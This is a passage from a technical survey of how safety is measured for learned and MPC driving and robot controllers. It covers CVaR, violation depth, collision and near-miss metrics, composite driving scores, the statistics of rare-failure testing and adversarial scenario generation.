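\text{share of steps} = \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad
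\text{share of episodes} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i > 0],
$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If all episodes have the same length, the first two measures carry the same information. They come apart when the simulator ends an episode at a crash. A car that hits a wall at the tenth step of every episode has a mean cost of only 1, so a limit of 25 on the mean cost would accept it. The same car violates its constraints in 10% of its steps and in 100% of its episodes.

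Even when episodes are equally long, the mean gives little information about how the violations are distributed. For example, two policies tested in 1,000-step episodes can both average 25 steps in violation per episode. Policy A violates the constraint for 25 steps in every episode, while policy B violates it for all 1,000 steps in 2.5% of episodes and never in the rest.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
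|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 25 | 25 |
| Share of steps in violation | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Share of episodes with any violation | 100% | 2.5% |
| Share of episodes with a cost above 25 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes | 25 | 250 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |

The first two rows don't distinguish the policies. B looks forty times safer in the third row, and A looks safer in the last three. Which policy is more dangerous depends on what counts as a violation. If it means driving slightly above a speed limit, A is a minor nuisance, while B occasionally ignores the limit for a whole run. If it means contact with a pedestrian, A is far worse, because it hits somebody in every episode, while B does so in one episode out of forty.

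### Averages over the worst episodes

The last two rows of the table are values of the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over a chosen share $\alpha$ of the worst outcomes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, define it for episode costs as

$$
\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,
$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of the episodes do not exceed. In practice, one sorts the episodes by cost and averages the most expensive ones. In 200 episodes, policy B would on average fail in five. The worst 5% are ten episodes, of which five cost 1,000 and five cost nothing, and their average is 500.

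A second common formula for CVaR can give the wrong value here. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also writes CVaR as $\mathbb{E}[C \mid C \ge F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)]$, the expected cost of all episodes at or above a threshold. The two formulas agree if costs vary continuously, but many episodes often have the same number of violating steps. For policy B and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is zero because 97.5% of the episodes cost nothing. The second formula therefore averages over every episode and gives 25 instead of 500.

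The related *value at risk* is the threshold itself. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) trains policies under a constraint of this type, which limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a budget. With a budget of 25 and a permitted probability of 5%, both A and B pass. Policy B would still pass if its bad episodes were ten times as long, because the constraint doesn't account for how far a cost exceeds the budget.

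CVaR accounts for the size of the excess, but it can miss failures that are much rarer than $\alpha$. A policy that fails for all 1,000 steps in one episode out of 1,000 has a $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ of 20, which is within a budget of 25. CVaR also has every weakness of the cost it averages. If a crash adds a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the worst episodes may have a low total cost. The designer then has to add a larger cost for crashes or report them separately.

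Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard safe reinforcement learning methods on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with 1,000-step episodes and a cost budget of 25 per episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and called it tail-safe if the ten worst had an average cost of at most 25. None of the reported results met this standard. The tail costs were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

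On the one task that all five methods attempted, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) was the only method with a mean cost within the budget of 25. Its mean cost was 19, but its cost in the worst 10% of episodes (the tail cost) was 139. TRPO-Lagrangian, a method with an adjustable penalty for violations, had a higher mean cost of 47 but a lower tail cost of 110, so which method looks safer depends on the measure. CPO also earned much less reward, 2.9 against 25.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian. These figures average only three training runs per method, so the exact gap is uncertain, but all the tail costs are far above the budget.

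Stricter constraints did not solve the problem in the navigation tasks with many hazards, across four families of methods that included some penalising the estimated tail directly. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst episodes stayed above about 130. On two simulated running robots with a speed limit, several methods brought the tail within the budget and kept a high reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the running robots could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and successful, which the navigation policies rarely did. A bad tail therefore does not always mean that the penalty was too low.

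### Depth of violation

Counting steps ignores how far the system goes beyond a limit. The *depth* of a violation is $\max(0, g)$, and a test can report its largest value in an episode or its sum over time,

$$
D_i^{\max} = \max_t\, \max\big(0, g(x_{i,t},u_{i,t})\big), \qquad
D_i^{\mathrm{sum}} = \sum_t \max\big(0, g(x_{i,t},u_{i,t})\big).
$$

If $g$ measures the distance beyond the edge of the track, its maximum is small for a car with one wheel on the kerb for 100 steps and large for a car that leaves the track at speed on a bend. The maximum does not measure how long the violation lasts. The sum mixes duration and depth, so 100 steps at one centimetre count as much as one step at a metre. With either measure, combining limits in different units, such as metres and metres per second, requires choosing weights. The harm can also depend on what lies beyond the limit, since ten centimetres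 over a painted line is different from ten centimetres into a wall.

*Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where count and severity lead to different conclusions. A simulated robot had to get around a circular obstacle, moving at constant speed and choosing only its direction. The paper compared a network that cloned an MPC with one trained on an objective built on the MPC's costs. The reference was an "optimal" policy that searched for the best action under that objective at every step. Each controller ran 500 times for 100 steps.

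The second network spent 108 steps inside the obstacle and the optimal policy spent 185, so the network was safer by that count. But the optimal policy's average constraint cost was 0.02, against 0.09 for the network, and Milios and colleagues describe the policy's violations as less severe. This cost comes from a learned estimate of the MPC's penalties, including those expected at later steps, so it only roughly measures how far each controller went into the obstacle. Some runs started so close to the obstacle that no controller could have avoided it.

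The cloned policy did badly on both measures, with 861 violating steps and a constraint cost of 3.4. The researchers trace such errors to situations where the MPC has several equally good solutions. If the MPC sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a network trained with squared error learns the average of the two, which leads straight into the obstacle.

### Collision rates and impact speed

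For cars and drones, the violation of greatest interest is usually a collision. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports several rates side by side, of which these two are the most common:

$$
\text{collision rate per episode} = \frac{\text{episodes with a collision}}{M}, \qquad
\text{collision rate per kilometre} = \frac{\text{number of collisions}}{\text{kilometres driven}}.
$$

It also gives collisions per 1,000 steps and the average number of steps between collisions. The choice of denominator can change how policies rank. Suppose two cars each crash in 5 of 100 episodes, but the first covers 100 metres per episode and the second a kilometre. Their rates per episode are equal, but the first car has ten times as many collisions per kilometre. The rate per kilometre can also be misleading, because many kilometres on an empty road can dilute the crashes at a few difficult junctions.

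Both rates depend on what the simulator registers as a collision. If an episode continues after the first contact, the simulator may count a car scraping along a wall as one collision or fifty. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports some false collision signals in HUGSIM, a driving simulator that reconstructs real scenes from recordings, because the simulated outlines of vehicles differ from their true size. The definition of a collision can also change between a simulation and the hardware test that follows it, in which case the simulation and hardware rates can't be compared.

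A collision rate is silent about severity, for which the simplest measure is the mean speed at impact,

$$
\bar{s} = \frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{col}}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{\mathrm{col}}} \lVert \mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{car},j} - \mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{other},j} \rVert,
$$

where $N_{\mathrm{col}}$ is the number of collisions and the two vectors are the velocities of the tested car and of whatever it hits. *CCFM* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenarios, uses this relative speed. *DriveMind* (2025) uses the tested vehicle's own speed instead. For a stationary car that another vehicle hits at 15 m/s, the first definition gives 15 and the second gives 0. Neither is the same as *delta-v*, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the crash. If two vehicles of equal mass collide and stick together, each one's delta-v is half the relative speed, and if the masses differ, the lighter vehicle has the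 larger change.

Mean impact speed covers only the runs that end in a collision, so it doesn't measure how often collisions happen. A policy that crashes once in 1,000 episodes, at 15 m/s, has a mean impact speed of 15 m/s. A policy that crashes 100 times in 1,000 episodes, always at 5 m/s, has a mean one third as high, although it crashes a hundred times as often. The mean can also hide one severe crash among many light ones. For example, nine contacts at 1 m/s and one at 20 m/s average 2.9 m/s. Researchers should therefore report both the number of collisions and the distribution of their speeds.

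### Near misses

When collisions are too rare to distinguish two good controllers, researchers also measure how close the car came to one. The *minimum distance* is the smallest gap between the car and any other road user during a run. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) converts this distance into a score when labelling possible speeds for training. A gap below 0.1 metres counts as a collision and scores 0, and a gap above 1 metre scores 1. The score rises linearly in between, so a gap of 0.55 metres scores 0.5.

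Distance alone takes no account of speed. A gap of 80 centimetres is unremarkable beside a parked car at 10 km/h but frightening for a cyclist whom a car overtakes at 100 km/h. *Time to collision* (TTC) includes the speeds. For a car behind another in the same lane, it is

$$
\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\mathrm{rear}} - v_{\mathrm{front}}} \quad \text{if } v_{\mathrm{rear}} > v_{\mathrm{front}},
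$$

and infinite otherwise. A gap of 20 metres that closes at 10 m/s gives a TTC of two seconds. *Senna-2* (2026) reports the share of driving clips in which the smallest TTC stays above one second, and the share in which it stays above two.

TTC assumes that both vehicles hold their speed, so it misses danger that depends on what the other driver does next. Suppose a car follows three metres behind a lorry, both at 30 m/s. The gap is constant, so the TTC is infinite. If the lorry brakes at 8 m/s² and the car brakes just as hard half a second later, the car hits the lorry one second after the lorry starts braking. The minimum distance would have revealed this risk before the crash. Conversely, a car that brakes late but under control behind a stationary queue may have a low TTC without being in danger.

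### Success, failure and fault

A low collision rate doesn't mean that the car reached its goal. DriveMind defines the *success rate* as the share of episodes in which the car reaches its goal without a collision. An episode can also fail because the car leaves the road, runs out of time or never moves, so success and collision rates need not add up to 100%. For example, a policy that freezes at the start has a collision rate near zero and a success rate of zero.

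Lin and colleagues tested a policy that came close to this extreme. AD-MLP chooses its path from the car's recent motion and a navigation command, without camera images. In ten scenes with aggressive traffic, it had the best no-collision score of the nine planners tested, 93.5 out of 100, but its average route completion was only 4.9%. The planner with the highest route completion reached 96.6%, with a no-collision score of 79.8. Ranking the planners by collisions alone would therefore put AD-MLP first, even though it barely moves. Definitions of route completion also differ: HUGSIM uses the fraction of the route covered, while DriveMind uses the share of episodes that reach the goal. A car that always stops halfway would score 50% under the first definition and 0% under the second.

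The same distinction matters for policies that do move. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt et al., 2026) tested driving policies on 10,000 nine-second scenes. One of them, SMART, had learned to imitate 52 days of human driving. It collided in 4.4% of scenes and left the road in 1.1%, but it reached its goal without doing either in only 65.4%. So at least 29% of its runs failed even though the car neither crashed nor left the road. These cars may have stopped short or headed elsewhere, but the success and collision rates don't show which.

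Cornelisse and colleagues also show why it matters who caused a collision. The other road users in their scenes repeat recorded movements and cannot react, so one may drive into the back of the tested car. They compared SMART with a reinforcement learning policy trained only against copies of itself, without human demonstrations. The reinforcement learning policy collided in 2.7% of scenes and SMART in 4.4%. Counting only collisions that the tested car caused reverses the order, with 2.1% for reinforcement learning and 1.6% for SMART. The paper gives a spread of 0.5 percentage points for the reinforcement learning policy's at-fault rate, so the second ranking is less certain than the first. SMART may have had more collisions that it did not cause because it drove more slowly than the recorded driver and got in the way of traffic that could not brake.

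The at-fault collision rate depends on how fault is defined. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) counts collisions at the front or side of the tested car as at-fault. This rule is easy to automate, but it leaves out collisions where the policy brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, and it includes those where another car swerves into the tested car's side. The evaluation of each scene also stops at the first collision of any kind, so a rear-end collision that the policy did not cause can end a run before the policy makes a mistake of its own. Reporting both the total and the at-fault collision rate keeps both kinds of error visible.

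### Composite driving scores

Driving benchmarks often combine such measurements into one number, and nuPlan's scores are among those built in this way. The usual recipe multiplies the penalties for serious failures by a weighted average of less serious qualities. Lin and colleagues give the formula for HUGSIM's driving score, called HD-Score:

$$
\text{HD-Score} = RC \times \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \left( NC_t \cdot DAC_t \cdot \frac{w_1\,TTC_t + w_2\,COM_t}{w_1 + w_2} \right).
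$$

Here $RC$ is the fraction of the route completed. At each step, $NC_t$ scores whether the car avoids a collision, $DAC_t$ whether it is in the drivable area, $TTC_t$ its time to collision, and $COM_t$ the comfort of the ride. A collision makes $NC_t$ zero, which makes the product for that step zero regardless of the other scores.

This arrangement stops a smooth ride from fully compensating for a crash within a step, but averaging over time and multiplying by $RC$ still let good driving elsewhere in the run offset the crash. Suppose one car covers 20% of its route and then waits safely for the rest of the run, with perfect scores at every step, for a total of 0.20. A second car covers 22%, drives perfectly for 49 steps and hits a pedestrian on the fiftieth, which ends the run. Its total is $0.22 \times 49/50 \approx 0.216$, so it scores higher than the car that stopped safely.

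Similarly, in the published results for the ten scenes with aggressive traffic, AD-MLP had an HD-Score of 4.3 and UniAD, a camera-based planner trained on human driving, had 4.5. But UniAD completed more than twice as much of its routes as AD-MLP and had a lower no-collision score (76.2 versus 93.5). Readers can't tell from the composite score that AD-MLP fails by hardly moving and that UniAD collides more.

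Lin and colleagues also tested their system without its collision predictor and one other component. In these scenes, the reduced version had a no-collision score of 82.4, higher than the full system's 76.8. The researchers attribute this to the short recordings before the crashes. A short recording alone would lower the score by giving each bad step more weight, so the score is probably high because no more collision signals are recorded after a run ends. Route completion shows the reduced version's worse performance much more clearly, at 57.7% against 95.1% for the full system.

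NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark that tests short planned paths from recorded and altered starting positions, gives a path a score of zero for any collision, departure from the drivable area, wrong direction of travel or traffic-light violation. Readers can't tell from a zero which of these happened, and the final average combines them with progress and comfort. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two versions of a planner on this benchmark. One had better no-collision scores from both kinds of starting position but a lower total, 50.1 against 54.7. It made less progress and, from the recorded positions, left the drivable area more often. A buyer who cared mainly about collisions would choose this version despite its lower total.

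*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of metric: safety (such as collision rate), functionality (such as route completion) and etiquette (such as average acceleration). Reporting the three separately makes it much harder for a gain in one to hide a loss in another.

### A faster planner with harder crashes

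Rowe and colleagues also give one of the clearest examples of what a composite score can miss. They started from DrivoR, a planner that receives camera images, proposes 64 possible paths and picks the one with the best predicted score. DrivoR usually learns by behaviour cloning from human driving, but their version learned from *self-play*, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a simulation and learn from their encounters.

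The training had three stages. First, reinforcement learning was used to train a teacher for 25 billion steps in a simplified traffic world, where the teacher received exact positions instead of images. The camera-based planner then learned from this teacher by DAgger in simple rendered scenes. Finally, the researchers adapted only the image-processing part so that the planner could work with real camera pictures.

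Both versions then drove through 345 HUGSIM scenarios in closed loop. The scenarios have four difficulty levels, with increasingly hostile behaviour from other road users.

| | Behaviour-cloned DrivoR | Self-play-trained DrivoR |
|---|---|---|
| HD-Score, easy | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| HD-Score, medium | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| HD-Score, hard | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| HD-Score, extreme | 32.5 | 21.6 |
| HD-Score, all scenarios | 35.7 | 38.5 |
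| Mean collision speed, all scenarios | 5.27 m/s | 1.95 m/s |

The cloned planner had a clear advantage on the extreme tier. Rowe and colleagues call this the only tier where it was ahead, although it also scored higher on the easy tier in their table. When they watched the extreme runs, they found that the cloned planner tended to drive fast and so escaped vehicles that were trying to hit it. The planner trained by self-play drove more cautiously, gave way to these vehicles and often got stuck.

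To check this explanation, they measured collision speeds over the whole evaluation set. The cloned planner's collisions were 2.7 times as fast on average. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a crash at 5.27 m/s involves about seven times as much energy as one at 1.95 m/s. HD-Score doesn't reflect this difference, because a collision at any speed sets the step's score to zero. On the extreme tier, the cautious planner lost points for getting stuck, while the faster one gained points for covering more of the route.

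The average collision speeds cover all four tiers, so they do not show whether the cloned planner crashed harder on the extreme tier. They also do not measure how often each planner crashed. The comparison does not fully separate imitation from reinforcement learning, because the self-play-trained planner imitated a teacher that had learned by reinforcement. The teacher's penalty for a collision grew with speed, and the researchers ran the self-play-trained planner with a "careful-driver" setting. The cloned planner had no comparable instruction, so part of the difference in collision speed probably comes from the planners' different objectives.

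## How many test runs does a claim about rare failures need?

Collision and violation rates come from a limited number of runs, and rarer failures take more runs to measure. Even a test with no failures is weak evidence of safety if it included few runs. A controller that fails in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure.

### A test without failures

Suppose that the runs are independent and that each one fails with the same unknown probability $p$. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit $p_U$ is the failure probability at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

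$$
(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.
$$

The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$. The limit is 9.5% after 30 clean runs, so a controller that never crashed in 30 runs could still crash almost once in ten. The limit falls to 5.8% after 50 clean runs and 2.3% after 128. The "95%" means that testers who always use this formula will set the limit below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time.

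To support a claim of at most one failure in a million runs, a test needs about three million runs without a failure. If each run is a nine-second driving scene, that is about 312 days of driving, which is feasible in a fast simulator. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs. The claim covers only the conditions that the test samples, so three million runs on dry roads don't establish a limit on the failure rate on ice.

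*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the same reasoning to real roads, with miles in place of runs. Its benchmark is the 2013 US rates of crashes, injuries and deaths for human drivers.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any such event to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
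| Miles to measure this rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The third row depends on how many events the test observes. With $x$ events, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ times the estimated rate, so a margin of 20% takes 96 events. The same formula applies in simulation, so measuring a 1% crash rate to within 20% of its value takes roughly 9,600 runs.

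For the last row, Kalra and Paddock used

$$
n = \lambda\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda}\right)^2,
$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda$ the lower rate of the automated cars. The two $z$ values, 1.645 and 0.842, correspond to a 5% risk of a false claim and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The difference between the rates enters as a square, so small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. An improvement of 5% in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the human rate as known exactly, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

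Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would need six weeks. The robotaxi company Waymo has since come close to that distance, reporting more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. But 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies during them.

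Claims about more frequent events need far fewer miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison over the first 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries than for human drivers. For severe crashes, a few million miles are too few. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have had a 30% chance of having no such crashes over that distance.

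### Comparing two policies

A comparison of two policies is less certain than either result alone, because chance affects both results. Suppose two learned racing controllers get 30 runs each, as in one study. The first finishes 28 safely and the second 24, so their failure rates are 6.7% and 20%, a threefold difference.

Fisher's exact test starts from the assumption that the controllers are equally safe. The eight failures would then be spread at random over the 60 runs, and the test adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as two against six:

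$$
p\text{-value} = 2\sum_{k=0}^{2}\frac{\binom{30}{k}\binom{30}{8-k}}{\binom{60}{8}} \approx 0.25.
$$

Equally safe controllers would thus produce such a gap, in either direction, in about a quarter of tests. The usual threshold is 5%, so these runs do not establish a difference, but they don't establish equal safety either. If the true failure rates were 6.7% and 20%, a test would need roughly 115 runs per controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

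A simulator can give both controllers the same starting positions and disturbances, and this pairing often makes the comparison more sensitive. McNemar's test, which suits paired results, uses only the scenarios where one controller failed and the other did not. In the best case for the first controller, its two failures occur in scenarios where the second also failed. That leaves four scenarios where only the second controller failed and none where only the first did. The p-value is still 0.125, so a test this small is inconclusive even with pairing.

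### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

If a test gives a p-value of 0.25, adding ten runs and testing again creates another opportunity for a false positive. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, simulated this practice with Barnard's test, a relative of Fisher's. Repeating the test as results came in produced false positives more often than the 5% it was meant to allow.

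Their alternative, STEP, is a *sequential test*, which lets the tester check the data repeatedly. The tester fixes the permitted error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, one per policy, the tester looks up the two success counts in a precomputed chart to see whether to declare one policy better or continue. An algorithm builds the chart by spreading the permitted error evenly over all the trials. At each step, it marks as many pairs of counts as possible as decisive while keeping the accumulated chance of a false positive within the amount allowed so far.

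On a real robot that folded towels, one policy succeeded in 56% of trials and another in 92%. Three sequential tests, including STEP, needed 17 to 23 trials per policy to detect the difference. For two policies that placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials, none of the three tests reached a decision after 100 trials per policy. In a simulated cube-stacking task, one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded in 3% of trials. With a permitted error of 1%, STEP needed 225 trials per policy to tell them apart, and the other two tests needed 329 and 417. Distinguishing a controller that fails in 3% of runs from one that never fails takes roughly as many runs, because it is the same comparison with success and failure swapped.

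STEP works only with pass-or-fail results. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test called N-SCORE for any score between 0 and 1. It keeps a running total of the evidence that starts at $X_0=1$ and changes after each pair of trials:

$$
X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big(1+\xi_{n-1}(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big).
$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the new and old policies' scores in trial $n$. The weight $\xi_{n-1}$, between 0 and 1, may depend only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the factor in brackets averages at most 1, and the probability that $X$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For an error rate of 5%, the tester can therefore stop and declare the new policy better once $X$ reaches 20.

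For example, let a safe run score 1 and a failure 0, and keep the weight at 0.5. Each pair in which only the new policy stays safe multiplies $X$ by 1.5, and each pair in which only the old policy stays safe halves it. Eight pairs of the first kind and none of the second bring $X$ to 25.6, which is enough to stop. Pairs with equal scores leave $X$ unchanged, so most runs contribute nothing when failures are rare.

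On existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of runs, and graded scores distinguished policies faster than success or failure alone. A safety test could use the depth of a violation or the smallest distance to another car, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The test would then compare the policies' average scores, which may not rank them in the same order as their crash rates.

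### Test runs and training seeds

The calculations so far treat a policy as fixed. They can support a claim about that policy, but not necessarily about the method that produced it. The same method gives different policies from different *training seeds*, the random starting points of training runs, and their failure rates $p_s$ can differ. If researchers train $m$ policies and test each in $n$ independent runs, the variance of the average failure rate is

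$$
\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_s(1-p_s)]}{mn},
$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the failure rates across seeds. More runs per policy reduce only the second term. Suppose the average failure rate is 10% and $\sigma_s$ is 4 percentage points. Three seeds with 10,000 runs each give a standard error of 2.3 points. Thirty seeds with ten runs each give 1.9 points, with a hundredth of the runs. Training is usually far more expensive than testing, which probably explains why many studies use only three seeds.

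A standard MPC controller has no training seed, so the uncertainty in its measured failure rate comes mainly from the test runs. A study that compares it with one trained policy may show which of the two is safer in the simulator, but not whether reinforcement learning with the same settings usually produces a safer policy than MPC.

Reporting only the best seed also introduces a bias. Suppose ten policies all have a true failure rate of 5.8%. Each has a 5% chance of 50 clean runs, but the chance that at least one of the ten has 50 clean runs is 40%. A researcher who reports only that policy, with an upper limit of 5.8%, greatly understates the risk of error. Selecting a policy on one set of runs and then testing it on new ones avoids this bias. The new limit is valid for the selected policy, which is what an engineer installing it needs. To judge a claim about the method, readers need the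 results of all seeds, including the worst, which for constrained learning can be much less safe than the average.

Repeating nearly identical starts overstates confidence in a similar way. If both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, ten runs from the same start are ten copies of one result. Fifty clean runs from five starts then count as five, and the upper limit is 45% instead of 5.8%. With some randomness in the runs, the effective number lies in between. A common approximation for $k$ starts with $m$ repeats each is

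$$
n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho},
$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs from the same start. For five starts, ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, it gives about nine independent runs.

The towel experiment used this design, with five starting positions repeated ten times each, although the theory behind STEP assumes a fresh random start for every trial. The two policies were snapshots from a single training run, taken after 10,000 and 80,000 steps. The result is therefore good evidence that the later snapshot was better from those five positions, but much weaker evidence about other positions or about longer training in general.

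### Searching for rare failures

When failures are too rare for ordinary sampling, researchers make dangerous situations more frequent in the test. *Importance sampling* does this while still estimating the ordinary failure rate. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in ordinary use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test. Each failure then counts with the weight $P/Q$:

$$
\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{failure in run } i]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim Q.
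$$

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one run out of 10,000, and a policy crashes in 10% of those runs and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000. If the test makes the car ahead brake hard in half of 1,000 runs, it will produce about 50 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the true probability of hard braking divided by its probability in the test, $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.0002/1000$, or one in 100,000. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need more than five million runs for the same precision.

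This efficiency depends on knowing where the failures are. The 500 runs without hard braking had no crashes, but by the zero-failure formula they only put an upper bound of 0.6% on the crash rate in such runs, which is 600 times the estimated total. If the policy also crashed in one of every 10,000 runs without hard braking, the test would probably include no such crash, and the standard error would still be small. The weights also require a credible value for $P$, here the frequency of hard braking on real roads. If the true frequency is twice the value used, the true crash rate is also twice the estimate.

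*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable way in which a system can fail. A search algorithm, often itself based on reinforcement learning, controls the disturbances $w_t$, such as sensor noise or the movements of a pedestrian, and solves

$$
\max_{w_0,\dots,w_{T-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log P(w_t \mid x_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure.}
$$

The search thus favors a pedestrian who steps out slightly early over one who sprints at the car. The algorithm receives a reward for causing a failure and for choosing probable disturbances, and a penalty that depends on how far a run was from failing. The search produces plausible failures that engineers can study and fix. It doesn't measure the total probability of failure, so it can't give a failure rate. If the search finds no failures, the system may be safe or the algorithm may have been too weak.

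In *adversarial traffic*, an algorithm controls other road users to cause a crash. Li and colleagues describe methods that train these vehicles by reinforcement learning, with the tested car as part of their environment. In one method, two vehicles learn to attack the car together. Other methods alter recorded or predicted paths until they lead to a dangerous encounter. Li and colleagues also note that "safety-critical scenario" has no clear definition. Their own definition includes bad weather, camera faults and misleading patterns on vehicles, as well as dangerous driving by others, so crash rates on "safety-critical scenarios" from different studies can refer to very different tests.

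### What a crash rate on adversarial scenarios means

If $P(k)$ is the share of ordinary runs that belong to type $k$, and $p_k$ is the crash rate in runs of that type, the crash rate across all ordinary runs is $\sum_k P(k)\,p_k$. An adversarial test estimates some of the $p_k$ but not the $P(k)$. A 30% crash rate in one type of situation adds three crashes per 100,000 trips if the situation occurs once in 10,000 trips, but only three per ten million if it occurs once in a million. For scenarios from a generator, usually nobody knows which frequency is closer to the truth. Some of these scenarios may also be impossible for any policy to survive.

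A comparison can also be biased if the scenarios were tuned against one of the policies. Suppose two policies each crash in 5% of scenarios, independently of each other. If a researcher tests both only on the scenarios in which the first one crashed, the measured crash rates will be 100% and about 5%. A policy also has an advantage if it was trained on scenarios from the generator used for the test. A fairer test would search equally long for scenarios in which each policy fails, and then run every policy on all the scenarios found.

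*CurricuVLM* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured crash rates on both kinds of scenario. The researchers used 400 recorded traffic scenes for training and 100 for testing in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. In the regular test, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. In the safety-critical test, the researchers' generator replaced these with plausible movements that were likely to cause a collision. The table gives crash rates averaged over three seeds.

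| Policy | Regular scenarios | Safety-critical scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| CLIC | 15.1% | 26.2% |
| CAT | 15.5% | 32.1% |
| CurricuVLM | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| SAC | 18.3% | 30.5% |
| TD3 | 18.9% | 39.7% |
| Behaviour cloning | 20.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO | 22.6% | 32.0% |

TD3, SAC and PPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. CLIC, CAT and CurricuVLM also use reinforcement learning, but select or generate difficult scenarios during training. The behaviour-cloning policy learned by copying 28,000 successful expert runs.

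Every policy crashed more often in the safety-critical scenarios, but by very different amounts. TD3 crashed slightly less often than behaviour cloning in the regular test and clearly more often in the safety-critical one, while PPO went from last place to fourth. A study that ran only one test would have reached a different conclusion about whether imitation or reinforcement learning crashes less, depending on which test it ran. The crash rates in both columns are far above those on real roads, since even the best policy crashed in about one in seven regular scenes.

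The changes in rank are less certain than they look in the table. Testing a single policy with a 30% crash rate on 100 scenarios gives a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points. The spreads that Sheng and colleagues report, mostly between one and four points, only reflect differences between seeds on the same 100 scenarios. The reported spread for another method, TD3-Lag, is exactly zero in both tests, which is implausible for three independent training runs.

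CurricuVLM had the lowest crash rate in the safety-critical test, but its rate was only 1.1 points below CLIC's. It had also trained on scenarios from the generator that produced this test, whereas the standard algorithms had trained only on regular traffic. CurricuVLM learns with TD3, so its 14.6-point advantage over plain TD3 shows that the extra training helped against this kind of attack. Measuring how much that training helps against other dangers would require scenarios from a generator that none of the methods had used in training.

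## What happened when all three were tested on the same task?

Most comparisons leave out one of the three methods. For example, the CurricuVLM tests had no MPC, and safe-control-gym has no imitation learner. *ConBaT* (Meng, Vemprala and colleagues, 2023) tested all three in a simulated office, and *Learn-to-Race* (Herman, Francis and colleagues, 2021) tested them on simulated race tracks. Neither study has a complete table of safety results for all three, and in both, the controllers differed in much more than the method.

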